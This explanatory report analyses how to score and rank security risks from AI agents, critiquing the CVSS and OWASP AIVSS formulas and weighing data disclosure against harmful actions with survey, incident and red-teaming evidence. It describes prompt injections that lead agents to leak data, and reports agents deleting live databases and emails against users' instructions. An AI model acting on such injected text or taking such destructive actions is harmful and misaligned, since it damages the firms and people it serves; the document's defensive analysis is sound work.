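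The loss of confidentiality is high if the attacker gets everything on the system, or gets only some restricted information that does direct, serious damage, such as an administrator's password. It is low if the loss is limited and does no such damage. The stolen supplier contract could therefore get either rating, depending on what a competitor could do with the terms.

The scores come from expert judgment. FIRST sorted about 15 million combinations of ratings into 270 groups of similar severity, asked experts to compare the groups, and used those comparisons to rank them. It then spread the groups along the scale and adjusted the scores slightly to separate the combinations within each group. FIRST intends these adjustments to be no larger than the uncertainty in the experts' ranking, so a difference of a tenth of a point means very little.

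Suppose anyone on the internet can easily exploit a flaw, with no account and no help from a user, and the attack affects only one system. NVD's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Calculator*, from the US National Vulnerability Database, gives these base scores:

| Harm | Confidentiality | Integrity | Availability | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited leak | Low | None | None | 6.9 |
| Serious leak | High | None | None | 8.7 |
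| Serious alteration | None | High | None | 8.7 |
| Serious outage | None | None | High | 8.7 |
| Serious leak and alteration | High | High | None | 9.3 |
| All three | High | High | High | 9.3 |

A serious leak, a serious alteration and a serious outage all score 8.7 in CVSS, so the scores give no general reason to rank data disclosure above or below the other two. A flaw that allows both a leak and an alteration scores only 0.6 higher, at 9.3, but this moves it from High to Critical. Scores of 9.0 and above are rated Critical, 7.0 to 8.9 High, 4.0 to 6.9 Medium, and 0.1 to 3.9 Low.

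A flaw that only leaks data from one system can therefore never be Critical on its base score. If it also exposes sensitive data on a second system, it scores 9.2, which is Critical. An analyst scoring the mail assistant would have to decide whether the firm's document store is part of the assistant or a separate system, and that decision could determine whether the flaw is rated Critical.

Analysts disagree about severity scores. For example, Microsoft and the National Vulnerability Database gave EchoLeak scores that would put the flaw in different severity bands.

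FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) warns that a base score measures severity and should not be used alone to assess risk. Organizations are supposed to adjust it for known attacks and for their own circumstances, such as how much they depend on keeping a system's data confidential. Published scores usually lack these adjustments because the National Vulnerability Database supplies only base scores.

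CVSS also rates only flaws that an attacker can exploit. The assistant's mistake of sending a contract to the wrong Maria would get no score unless the firm found an exploitable weakness that caused it.

CVSS may be too coarse even for attacks. Nagaraja and Bahsi cite a study by Bahar and Wazan, which found that the previous version, 3.1, hardly distinguished between individual attacks on language models. Nagaraja and Bahsi score whole attack paths instead, so a prompt injection that needs a stolen password gets a different score from one that needs only an email, even if the injected text is the same.

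### The AIVSS formula

AIVSS keeps the CVSS base score and adds to it. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates version 0.8 to March 19, 2026, and the security vendor Spektion (2026) still listed it as current in mid-2026.

The project reasons that an agent can make an ordinary flaw much more harmful. OWASP gives the example of SQL injection, a flaw that lets an attacker send commands to a database. In a passive reporting tool, it might have a base score of 8.0. In an agent that can read the database, interpret the contents and email them to a competitor, the same flaw could be catastrophic.

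An assessor rates the agent on ten factors. A factor scores 0 if the agent lacks the characteristic, 0.5 if it has it in a limited form, and 1 if it has it fully. The mail assistant might get these ratings:

| Factor | Mail assistant | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Sends mail without approval | 1 |
| Tools | Can read and send, within set limits | 0.5 |
| Language | Plain-language requests control its actions | 1 |
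| Context | Uses a narrow range of signals to decide | 0.5 |
| Non-determinism | May respond differently to the same input | 1 |
| Opacity | Keeps incomplete logs | 0.5 |
| Persistence | Remembers things across sessions | 1 |
| Identity | Switches between limited roles for different tools | 0.5 |
| Multi-agent interaction | Works alone | 0 |
| Self-modification | Cannot change its own setup | 0 |
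| **Factor sum** | | **6** |

The assessor then uses two formulas:

Uplift = (10 − base) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier

Score = (base + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already using the flaw, 0.97 if someone has published a working demonstration, and 0.5 if no exploit is known. OWASP recommends 0.97 as the default. It sets the first two values close together because an attack on an agent may be plain text that anyone can copy, and because attackers can use their own agents to turn a demonstration into a working attack.

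The mitigation factor is 1 if the firm has weak defenses or none, 0.83 if its defenses are partial, and 0.67 if they are strong and tested. The default is 1, so a firm has to show that its defenses work before it can claim a lower score.

Suppose the flaw behind the contract theft has a base score of 7.0. This is lower than the 8.7 for a serious leak in the earlier table, as it might be if the attack works only when the employee asks for a summary. With a published demonstration and no effective defenses, the calculation is:

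- Uplift: (10 − 7.0) × 0.6 × 0.97 = 1.746
- Score: 7.0 + 1.746 = 8.746, which rounds to 8.7

With strong defenses, the score is 8.746 × 0.67, or 5.9. This is lower than the CVSS base score, even though OWASP calls that score the "baseline risk floor". The mitigation factor applies to the whole total, including the part from CVSS, so no flaw with strong defenses can score above 6.7, which is Medium, and no flaw with partial defenses can score above 8.3. An assessor's opinion of the defenses can therefore affect the score more than anything about the flaw.

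### Why the formula compresses differences

A second flaw in the same assistant has a base score of 9.0 and gets an uplift of only 0.58, for a final score of 9.6. The gap between the two flaws' scores shrinks from 2.0 points to about 0.8, before rounding.

The gaps between scores shrink because the uplift is a fixed share of the distance between the base score and 10. For the mail assistant, that share is 0.6 × 0.97, or 58.2 percent, so the gap between any two of its flaws shrinks to 41.8 percent of its original size. A gap of 2.0 becomes 2.0 × 0.418 = 0.84. In a more capable agent, the gaps shrink further. If all ten factors are 1 and attackers are using the flaws, every unmitigated flaw scores exactly 10.

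The formula would also give a score of 5.8 to a flaw in the mail assistant that does no harm and has a base score of 0. Without some credit for defenses, no flaw in this assistant could be rated Low.

The compression affects data disclosure. In the CVSS table, a serious leak scored 8.7 and a serious leak with alteration scored 9.3, which put them in different bands. With the mail assistant's factors and no mitigation, they score 9.5 and 9.7, which are both Critical. OWASP tells users to treat scores in the same band as equivalent, so a firm that followed this advice would give the two flaws the same priority.

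Some compression may be justified, because an agent can chain small weaknesses together and a low base score may therefore understate the risk. OWASP advises firms to treat a large uplift as a sign that the agent's freedom is the main problem, and to restrict its tools, memory or autonomy before working on the technical flaw. This is sensible advice for the mail assistant, because nobody has a reliable patch for prompt injection. But the formula raises the score of every low-rated flaw, including those that autonomy and a long memory do not make worse, such as a leak of the assistant's standard greeting.

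### OWASP's scores for its ten core risks

OWASP illustrates the formula with one scenario for each of its ten core risks, assuming a published demonstration and no effective defenses. The table lists the risks in the same order as the document.

| Core risk | Scenario | Base | Factor sum | AIVSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool misuse | Injected instructions make an agent infect internal systems | 9.4 | 9.0 | 9.9 |
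| 2. Access control violation | An agent keeps administrator credentials from an earlier session | 8.7 | 8.0 | 9.7 |
| 3. Cascading failures | A crafted message causes errors in downstream agents | 7.1 | 8.0 | 9.4 |
| 4. Orchestration and multi-agent exploitation | An attacker compromises the agent that directs the others | 9.4 | 9.5 | 10.0 |
| 5. Identity impersonation | An attacker uses a deepfake to extort a chief executive | 7.4 | 7.5 | 9.3 |
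| 6. Memory and context manipulation | An insider corrupts a document store and an agent leaks company data | 5.8 | 7.5 | 8.9 |
| 7. Critical systems interaction | False readings make an agent shut off a city's water | 6.9 | 7.5 | 9.2 |
| 8. Supply chain | A compromised software library takes over the host computer | 9.3 | 6.5 | 9.7 |
| 9. Untraceability | Several agents produce missing or incorrect logs | 5.3 | 6.5 | 8.3 |
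| 10. Goal and instruction manipulation | Gradual prompt injection makes an assistant give inaccurate results | 2.1 | 6.5 | 7.1 |

The base scores span 7.3 points, while the final scores span only 2.9. The uplift raises the number of Critical scenarios from three to seven. OWASP says scores within a band are equivalent, so the final scores do not rank those seven.

In OWASP's own examples, the uplift makes only two scenarios swap places, cascading failures and identity impersonation, which started 0.3 points apart. OWASP nevertheless says that the uplift can "significantly reshuffle" the order of findings.

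No scenario involves only a leak, so the table can't show where data disclosure would rank on its own. The five scenarios with a high loss of confidentiality also have a high loss of integrity. The memory scenario is the closest to a disclosure case because the agent leaks internal company data. OWASP rates the loss of confidentiality there as low because the leak is incidental and does not expose the whole system. An analyst could defend a high rating under the CVSS definition if the leaked data were damaging enough.

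The scores also depend heavily on which scenario represents each risk. Goal manipulation comes last because its scenario ends in inaccurate answers. Elsewhere in the document, OWASP describes a goal manipulation attack in which a hostile email makes an agent find sensitive information, send it to the attacker and delete the email. If that attack had a base score of 7.0 and the same factors, it would score 8.9 instead of 7.1.

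The published scenario is rated High partly because of one debatable factor rating. OWASP gives the assistant a full point for self-modification because it "updates its own goal state". Under OWASP's rubric, however, agents get a full point only if they can alter their tools or control flow, or write and run code, and half a point if they can change only their own prompts or configuration. Half a point seems at least as defensible here, and would reduce the factor sum to 6 and the score to 6.7, which is Medium instead of High.

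The order of OWASP's list matches neither its survey nor its calculated scores. OWASP says it lists the risks "in descending order of expert-assessed severity", starting with tool misuse and access control violation. But in its December 2025 survey, the risks just behind access control violation were critical systems interaction and goal manipulation, which are seventh and tenth on the list. The calculated scores put orchestration at the top. OWASP presents the survey as a check on the model rather than a replacement for it, which explains why the survey didn't change the scores but leaves unclear which experts' assessments the list follows.

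### Limits of the arithmetic

The ratings behind AIVSS are ordinal, which means they rank things without measuring the distances between them. An agent with full autonomy has more than one with partial autonomy, but nobody has shown that it has exactly twice as much. OWASP acknowledges that its final scores are ordinal too, and tells users never to average them because the result would have no meaningful interpretation. Yet the formula itself averages ten ordinal ratings.

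The formula also gives every factor the same weight. Suppose the firm requires an employee to approve everything the mail assistant does. Autonomy falls from 1 to 0, and the score falls from 8.7 to 8.5. Removing the assistant's memory instead would lower persistence from 1 to 0 and give the same score. Approval could have stopped the contract from reaching the stranger, but removing the memory would not have, because the hostile message and the theft occurred in one session. OWASP publishes a separate table showing which factors matter most for each risk, but the formula doesn't use it.

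AIVSS has no term for how sensitive the data are or how many people a leak affects. A flaw that exposes one damaging contract and a flaw that exposes a million medical records can both get a high confidentiality rating, and in the same agent they could get identical scores. FIRST expects organizations to consider the number of affected customers, financial losses and legal requirements separately from CVSS. CVSS has an optional label that distinguishes an attack on a single email client from one on a central email server, but it doesn't affect the score.

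The gap also affects other kinds of harm. OWASP's scenario in which a whole city loses its water scores 9.2, below the 9.7 for a compromised software library. Organizations can record a danger to human safety when they adjust a CVSS score to their own circumstances, but OWASP's example uses only the base score.

Version 0.5 of AIVSS addressed the first of these omissions with a metric called "Data Sensitivity", according to *AIVSS Scoring System for OWASP* by Precize, a security company involved in the project. Version 0.8 does not include this metric among its ten factors, which describe what an agent can do, not what it handles. Restoring it would help separate the contract from the medical records, though a three-point scale would still be a crude way to compare them.

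The score also contains no probability. The threat multiplier reflects whether a working exploit exists, not how often an attack on a particular firm would succeed. In the memory-poisoning test by Microsoft's red team, for example, the attack succeeded more than twice as often after one change to the assistant's instructions. That change would probably not affect the ten factors or the score.

Unpredictable behavior can raise an agent's score, because an agent gets a full point for non-determinism if its responses vary unpredictably and none if it always responds the same way. If the mail assistant leaked the contract every time it received the hostile message, its factor sum would be 5 and its score 8.5. If it leaked the contract only occasionally, it would keep its original score of 8.7. Unpredictable agents are harder to test, which is a fair reason for concern, but a firm would suffer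 fewer leaks with the assistant that leaks only occasionally, despite its higher score.

OWASP concedes several of these points. It says its scores are one of many inputs to a firm's decisions, and that the decimals come from the calculation and don't reflect real differences in danger. It calls the 0.67 for strong defenses provisional and plans to revise it once organizations report how well their defenses work. These caveats make the scores safer to use, but they also weaken the case for a detailed formula. If only the bands matter, an assessor could choose a band directly and explain the choice.

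The project is already developing a similar companion method based on Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, in which an organization answers a series of questions to arrive at a decision instead of a number. CERT/CC's *CVSS v4* shows that CVSS can also work without calculating a score, by using tables that turn an analyst's ratings into a severity band. A decision tree for agents could include early questions about whether the agent handles medical records and how many patients they cover, and require human approval for outgoing messages if the answers are serious enough.

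## Whether data disclosure should rank above harmful actions

CVSS gives a serious leak and a serious alteration the same score, so a firm deciding which to address first needs other criteria, such as how often each happens and whether anyone can repair the damage. One can argue for ranking data disclosure first, for ranking harmful actions first, or for waiting to rank them until one knows what a particular agent does.

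Comparing data disclosure with harmful actions requires a narrow definition of "harmful action". Emailing a contract to a stranger is an action and does harm, so under a broad definition nearly every disclosure by an agent would also count as a harmful action. Here, a harmful action is one that changes something other than who has the data, for example by deleting a file, paying an invoice or shutting down a server.

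### The argument for disclosure

The argument for putting disclosure first has four premises:

1. Data disclosure is the most common harm that agents cause.
2. Nobody can undo it.
3. It triggers legal duties, such as notifying a regulator.
4. Agents gather sensitive data in one place, so a single failure can reveal a lot.

The first premise matters most. A permanent harm that almost never happens could reasonably rank below a repairable one that happens every week.

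### Survey evidence on frequency

The Cloud Security Alliance (2026) surveyed 418 IT and security professionals online in January 2026. Of these, 65 percent said their organization had experienced at least one incident related to AI agents in the past year. Within that group, 61 percent (about 40 percent of all respondents) reported data exposure, 43 percent operational disruption and 35 percent financial losses.

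This seems to support the first premise, but the percentages add up to 139, so respondents could report more than one consequence. Claw Times lists two more from the same survey, unintended actions in business processes (41 percent) and service delays (31 percent). Harmful actions could cause any of the four consequences other than data exposure. The share of respondents who reported at least one of those four could be anywhere from slightly more than 43 percent, if the answers came mostly from the same people, to nearly everyone, if they came mostly from different people. The figure for data exposure falls within that range, so the published results don't show which harm was more common.

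"Exposure" is also broader than disclosure. A respondent could reasonably report a password that an agent left on a public page, even if nobody found it.

People can report only the incidents they notice. In the survey, 68 percent of respondents were confident that they could see their organization's agents, yet 82 percent had discovered an unknown agent in the past year. A crashed service is easier to notice than a quiet data leak, so the survey may understate disclosure. No respondent said their incidents had no material business impact, which is also odd because security teams deal with many minor incidents. Respondents may have counted only the serious ones.

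Token Security, which sells software for controlling agents' access, paid for the survey and helped write the questionnaire. The Cloud Security Alliance's own analysts interpreted the answers. Such a company benefits when agent incidents look common, but it has less reason to care whether exposure or disruption ranks first, because it can sell protection against both. The sponsorship is therefore a better reason to doubt the 65 percent figure than the order of the consequences.

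### Public incidents

In public reports of real-world harm, by contrast, destroyed data is more common than data disclosure. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam et al., 2026) studied 199 incidents first reported between January 2025 and October 2026. In 72 of them, an agent caused harm outside a test or demonstration. The most common harm was destroyed data, with 32 incidents, while data disclosure accounted for 10. Only 2 of the 72 involved prompt injection, and 62 had no attacker.

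Wang and colleagues also examined 76 prompt injections that researchers had demonstrated on commercial products, and found the opposite pattern. Of these, 44 disclosed data and 27 changed a system without authorization. One likely reason is that a researcher can prove a leak with a test account and invented secrets, without damaging anything.

This difference may also explain why disclosure ranked high in OWASP's incident data, which includes flaws with no known victims. Disclosure may be the most common result of known flaws but not of actual incidents.

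The 72 incidents are not a fair sample either. Wang and colleagues included an event only if an agent acted through a tool, which would exclude an assistant that draws on shared memory and reveals a colleague's planned dismissal. Deletions are also easier to notice than leaks. In *Silent Egress*, a 2026 study of leaks by agents, 95 percent of successful attacks sent data out through network requests while the agent's reply looked harmless, so a victim might never report the leak.

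Reporting laws create a bias in the opposite direction. *The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) notes that a public database of breaches carries a warning that legal requirements affect which breaches become public. A firm may have to announce that it leaked customers' details, but not that an agent deleted a week of the firm's own work.

Nobody knows which bias is larger. The first premise is plausible, but the best collection of real-world incidents contradicts it, and the survey that seems to support it is inconclusive.

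### Permanence, law and concentration

The second premise holds for a diagnosis or a trade secret but is weaker for passwords and keys, which a firm can replace. Kumar and colleagues' registry includes a research demonstration that found 11,908 working credentials. The affected companies then replaced or revoked keys, which stops further use of the old ones but doesn't retrieve anything a thief has already copied.

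Harmful actions can be permanent too. One agent in Wang and colleagues' collection mistakenly transferred about $441,000 in cryptocurrency, and the owner in such a case usually has no bank to ask for a refund. Deleted data can't always be restored either, because an agent with broad enough access can also delete the backup. Kumar and colleagues could not compare reversibility across their 487 records because the sources rarely gave enough information. The claim that disclosure is harder to undo therefore rests on reasoning about particular kinds of data, not on a count of cases.

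The law supports ranking disclosure above harmful actions less than it seems to, because the European definition of a personal data breach covers destruction, loss and alteration as well as disclosure. If an agent wipes a clinic's patient database, the clinic may have to notify a regulator even though no outsider saw a record. A leaked supplier contract that names no individual may not trigger that duty. The law therefore gives firms a reason to protect personal data from harmful actions as well as from disclosure.

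Agents do gather documents and keys in one place, as the fourth premise states, but this also increases the possible damage from harmful actions, because a key that opens a customer database may also allow its holder to delete it. Concentration probably increases disclosure more than harmful actions in firms that let agents read widely but change little, which is a sensible way to set permissions.

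Comparing the costs of data disclosure and harmful actions might settle which should rank higher, but no one has comparable figures. Leung and colleagues compared AI threats with insurance products, but they recorded what insurers publicly say they cover, not what insurers have paid out. They also point out that the same loss can count as a cyber incident, a technology error or a crime, so even payment records would need careful sorting before anyone could use them to tell which harm costs more.

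### The argument for harmful actions

One argument for ranking harmful actions above data disclosure is that they can do damage sooner. A deleted database hurts a firm at once, whereas a leaked contract hurts it when someone uses it. Wang and colleagues describe a coding agent that removed the live systems of DataTalks.Club and an email assistant that deleted more than 200 messages. The assistant's user had told it to suggest deletions, not carry them out, but it lost that instruction when it condensed its record of the conversation.

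Wang and colleagues also tested whether current models repeat such mistakes. They rebuilt incidents in a simulated environment, each with a matching version that lacked the suspected cause. For the Replit database deletion, they gave agents a bug to fix and a set of software tests to run. Running the tests erased the live database in the first version but used a temporary database in the second. Agents erased the live database in about half of the sessions with the first version and in none of the 15 with the second. Across 108 rebuilt cases, agents based on five current models repeated the reported mistake in 18 to 33 percent of sessions.

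The same agents resisted well-known injection attacks much better, causing harm in only 2 of 180 sessions that recreated published exploits, including EchoLeak. This suggests a firm using a current model should worry more about ordinary accidents than about those particular leaks. It doesn't show that leaks are under control, because attackers can write new messages. Some of the recreated products also lacked a feature that the original attack needed, such as automatic image loading, and several attacks worked on at least one model once the researchers added the missing feature.

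The argument's second premise is that harmful actions increase with autonomy. Kumar and colleagues' registry seems to strongly support this. Among incidents in which a generative AI system acted, the share with real-world harm was 8 percent each for assistants and agents that needed approval, 24 percent for partly autonomous agents and 54 percent for fully autonomous ones.

Most of that pattern comes from how the records reached the registry. Researchers' demonstrations or reports of flaws, which rarely involve real harm, made up 76 of the 83 records about assistants but only 26 of the 59 about fully autonomous agents. When Kumar and colleagues gave each group in their full catalog the same mix of sources, the shares became 42, 41, 34 and 45 percent, with no steady rise. They warn against inferring an effect of autonomy from either set of figures. Their employer sells security products for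 agents, so the warning doesn't obviously serve their employer's interests.

Autonomy probably still makes a difference, since an agent that must ask before every payment has fewer chances to make a bad one. But autonomy also gives an agent more chances to disclose data, as the Medicare breach showed. Ranking harmful actions first because of autonomy would require evidence that they increase faster than disclosure as agents become more autonomous, and neither study measures that.

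The third premise is that disclosure often results from a harmful action. In one case from Wang and colleagues, coding agents published internal screenshots in public code repositories under employees' accounts. Requiring approval for each publication could have prevented the leak along with other unwanted changes. This is a good reason to control actions early, but it does little to show which harm is worse.

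Preventing disclosure can also prevent harmful actions, because disclosure sometimes comes first, as when a thief uses a leaked key to delete files. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, they reached internal datasets and service credentials and moved into several of its computing clusters.

### Attacks on data and attacks on actions

A large red-teaming competition showed that attackers can make AI agents disclose data and take harmful actions, but it did not show which is easier. Gray Swan, an AI security company, ran the competition with the UK AI Security Institute and several AI developers. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) helped analyze the results.

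CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* reports that over 400 participants made more than 250,000 attempts to hijack 13 models, and succeeded at least once against every model. According to the full paper, *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026), 464 participants made 271,588 attempts, of which 8,648 succeeded.

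Each participant saw an agent partway through an ordinary task and could write one piece of the data the agent was about to read, such as an email or a product review. The participant knew exactly what the agent had to do for the attack to succeed. A program usually checked whether the agent had done it, and a language model usually judged whether the agent's reply hid the attack from the user. In most scenarios, an attack had to pass both checks.

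Attack success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Dziemian and colleagues consider these rates an upper bound for attacks of this kind, because real attackers usually know less about the agent's task and tools. The models are also about a year old. But even a low rate can matter to a firm whose agent reads thousands of outside messages a day.

The competition's scenarios included both data disclosure and harmful actions. One attacker tried to make an agent attach a financial statement to a calendar invitation, while others tried to make agents open a garage door or mark an urgent email as read. Dziemian and colleagues report attack success by model and by type of agent, but not separately for data disclosure and harmful actions. The competition therefore supports taking both risks seriously but gives no reason to rank one above the other.

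An earlier competition by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute did separate them. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) covers 1.8 million attempts against 22 models and gives these success rates:

| Attacker's aim | Direct injection | Indirect injection | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obtain confidential data | 7.8% | 29.8% | 17.1% |
| Cause a prohibited action | 4.2% | 36.8% | 15.9% |

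Attackers did better at obtaining data when they typed instructions directly to the agent, and better at causing actions when they hid instructions in something the agent read. Overall, they did slightly better at obtaining data, but that lead depends on how many attempts of each kind they made.

If a share *x* of attacks on an agent is indirect and the rates above apply, the expected success rate, in percent, is 7.8 + 22.0*x* for data and 4.2 + 32.6*x* for actions. The rate for actions is higher when *x* is above about 0.34, or when more than about a third of the attacks are indirect.

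These rates come from old models in simulated settings, and the scenarios for data may have been harder or easier than those for actions. They also measure how often an attack worked, not how much damage it would have done. But they suggest that the order depends partly on how attackers reach the agent.

"Harmful actions" may also be too broad a group to rank as one. In tests on phone-operating agents, *MobileProbe* (2026) found that attacks on integrity (altering something) succeeded 89 to 92 percent of the time, attacks on confidentiality (stealing data) 85 to 89 percent, and attacks on availability (disabling something) 75 to 81 percent. By this measure, data theft falls between two kinds of harmful action. The paper attributes the lower rate for availability to the fact that these attacks require the agent to fail at the user's task, which conflicts with its instructions, whereas the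 other attacks only add a step.

### Two deployments

If the order depends on the agent, a firm should rank the risks of each deployment separately. For example, a clinic's assistant might answer questions from medical records that it can read but not change, while an agent that runs a software company's servers might be able to restart machines, edit settings and delete databases.

| | Medical-records assistant | Server agent |
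|---|---|---|
| Data it can read | Thousands of patients' records | Logs, settings and some keys |
| What it can change | Nothing | Almost anything on the servers |
| Serious disclosure | A diagnosis reaches another patient | A key reaches an outsider |
| Serious harmful action | None through its tools | It deletes a live database and the backup |
| Likely route for an attack | A user's question | Text planted in a log |
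| First priority | Data disclosure | Harmful actions |

For the clinic, disclosure ranks first in both likelihood and severity. The assistant has no tool for deleting a record, but it could reveal one to the wrong person, and the clinic could not undo the disclosure. In the 2025 competition, a user persuaded a medical assistant to open another patient's records. The clinic's most useful control is to check the user's access rights outside the model at every search.

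For the software company, a leaked key is serious but replaceable, while a deleted database could stop the service for every customer. Attackers can plant instructions in logs, and an agent can also delete the wrong database without an attacker. The company should keep the keys to its live systems away from the agent where possible and require approval for deletions.

The competition's rates support the same conclusion. If only 10 percent of attacks on the clinic's assistant were indirect, the formulas would give success rates of 10.0 percent for data disclosure and 7.5 percent for harmful actions. If 90 percent of attacks on the server agent were indirect, the rates would be 27.6 percent for data disclosure and 33.5 percent for harmful actions. The real difference for the clinic would be larger, because its assistant cannot change anything.

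However, requiring approval can reduce the share of tasks that agents complete. In Wang and colleagues' tests, agents caused no harm when a simulated user had to confirm their actions. But one model, GPT-5.6-luna, completed only 7 of 27 tasks (26%) under that rule, compared with 94 of 234 (40%) without any defense. The software company might require approval only for changes it cannot easily reverse.

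Small changes to either agent could reverse the order of its risks. If the clinic lets its assistant edit records, the assistant could delete a patient's allergy and a doctor could then prescribe a dangerous drug. That would probably be worse than disclosing the allergy. If the software company stores customers' medical files on its servers and lets the agent read them, disclosure might become the main risk. The ranking therefore depends less on the type of business than on what the agent can read, what it can change and who can influence it.

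The six agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which would rule out both deployments. Firms that go ahead anyway need to know which of the two conditions they are breaking, because the clinic and the software company need different protections.

### Whether a general order is still useful

A firm can rank each deployment separately only if it knows which agents it has. Most respondents to the Cloud Security Alliance survey had found at least one agent they did not know about. A firm cannot assess the permissions of an agent it has not found, so it needs a general rule for deciding what to look for first. Organizations that publish risk lists for thousands of firms also need a general rule, because they cannot inspect each firm's agents.

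How firms use agents now gives some support for ranking disclosure first by default. In the survey, 53 percent of respondents said their organizations let agents handle low-risk tasks alone but had people review higher-risk actions. Only 13 percent reported fully autonomous agents. Human review probably catches more payments and deletions than leaks, since few firms require approval each time an agent opens a document. Disclosure would then be the less controlled risk in many organizations.

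That default would suit coding agents poorly. They were involved in 67 of the 199 incidents that Wang and colleagues studied, more than any other kind of agent, and many of them can run commands that delete files or change live systems. A firm that applied the default to every agent might spend months checking outgoing messages while one agent still had permission to erase the customer database.

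A firm can avoid much of this problem by checking whether each agent it finds can read sensitive data and whether it can make a serious change without approval. If an agent can do only one of these, the firm knows which risk to address first. If it can do both, the firm has to estimate the likely damage from each, though removing one of the two permissions may be quicker.
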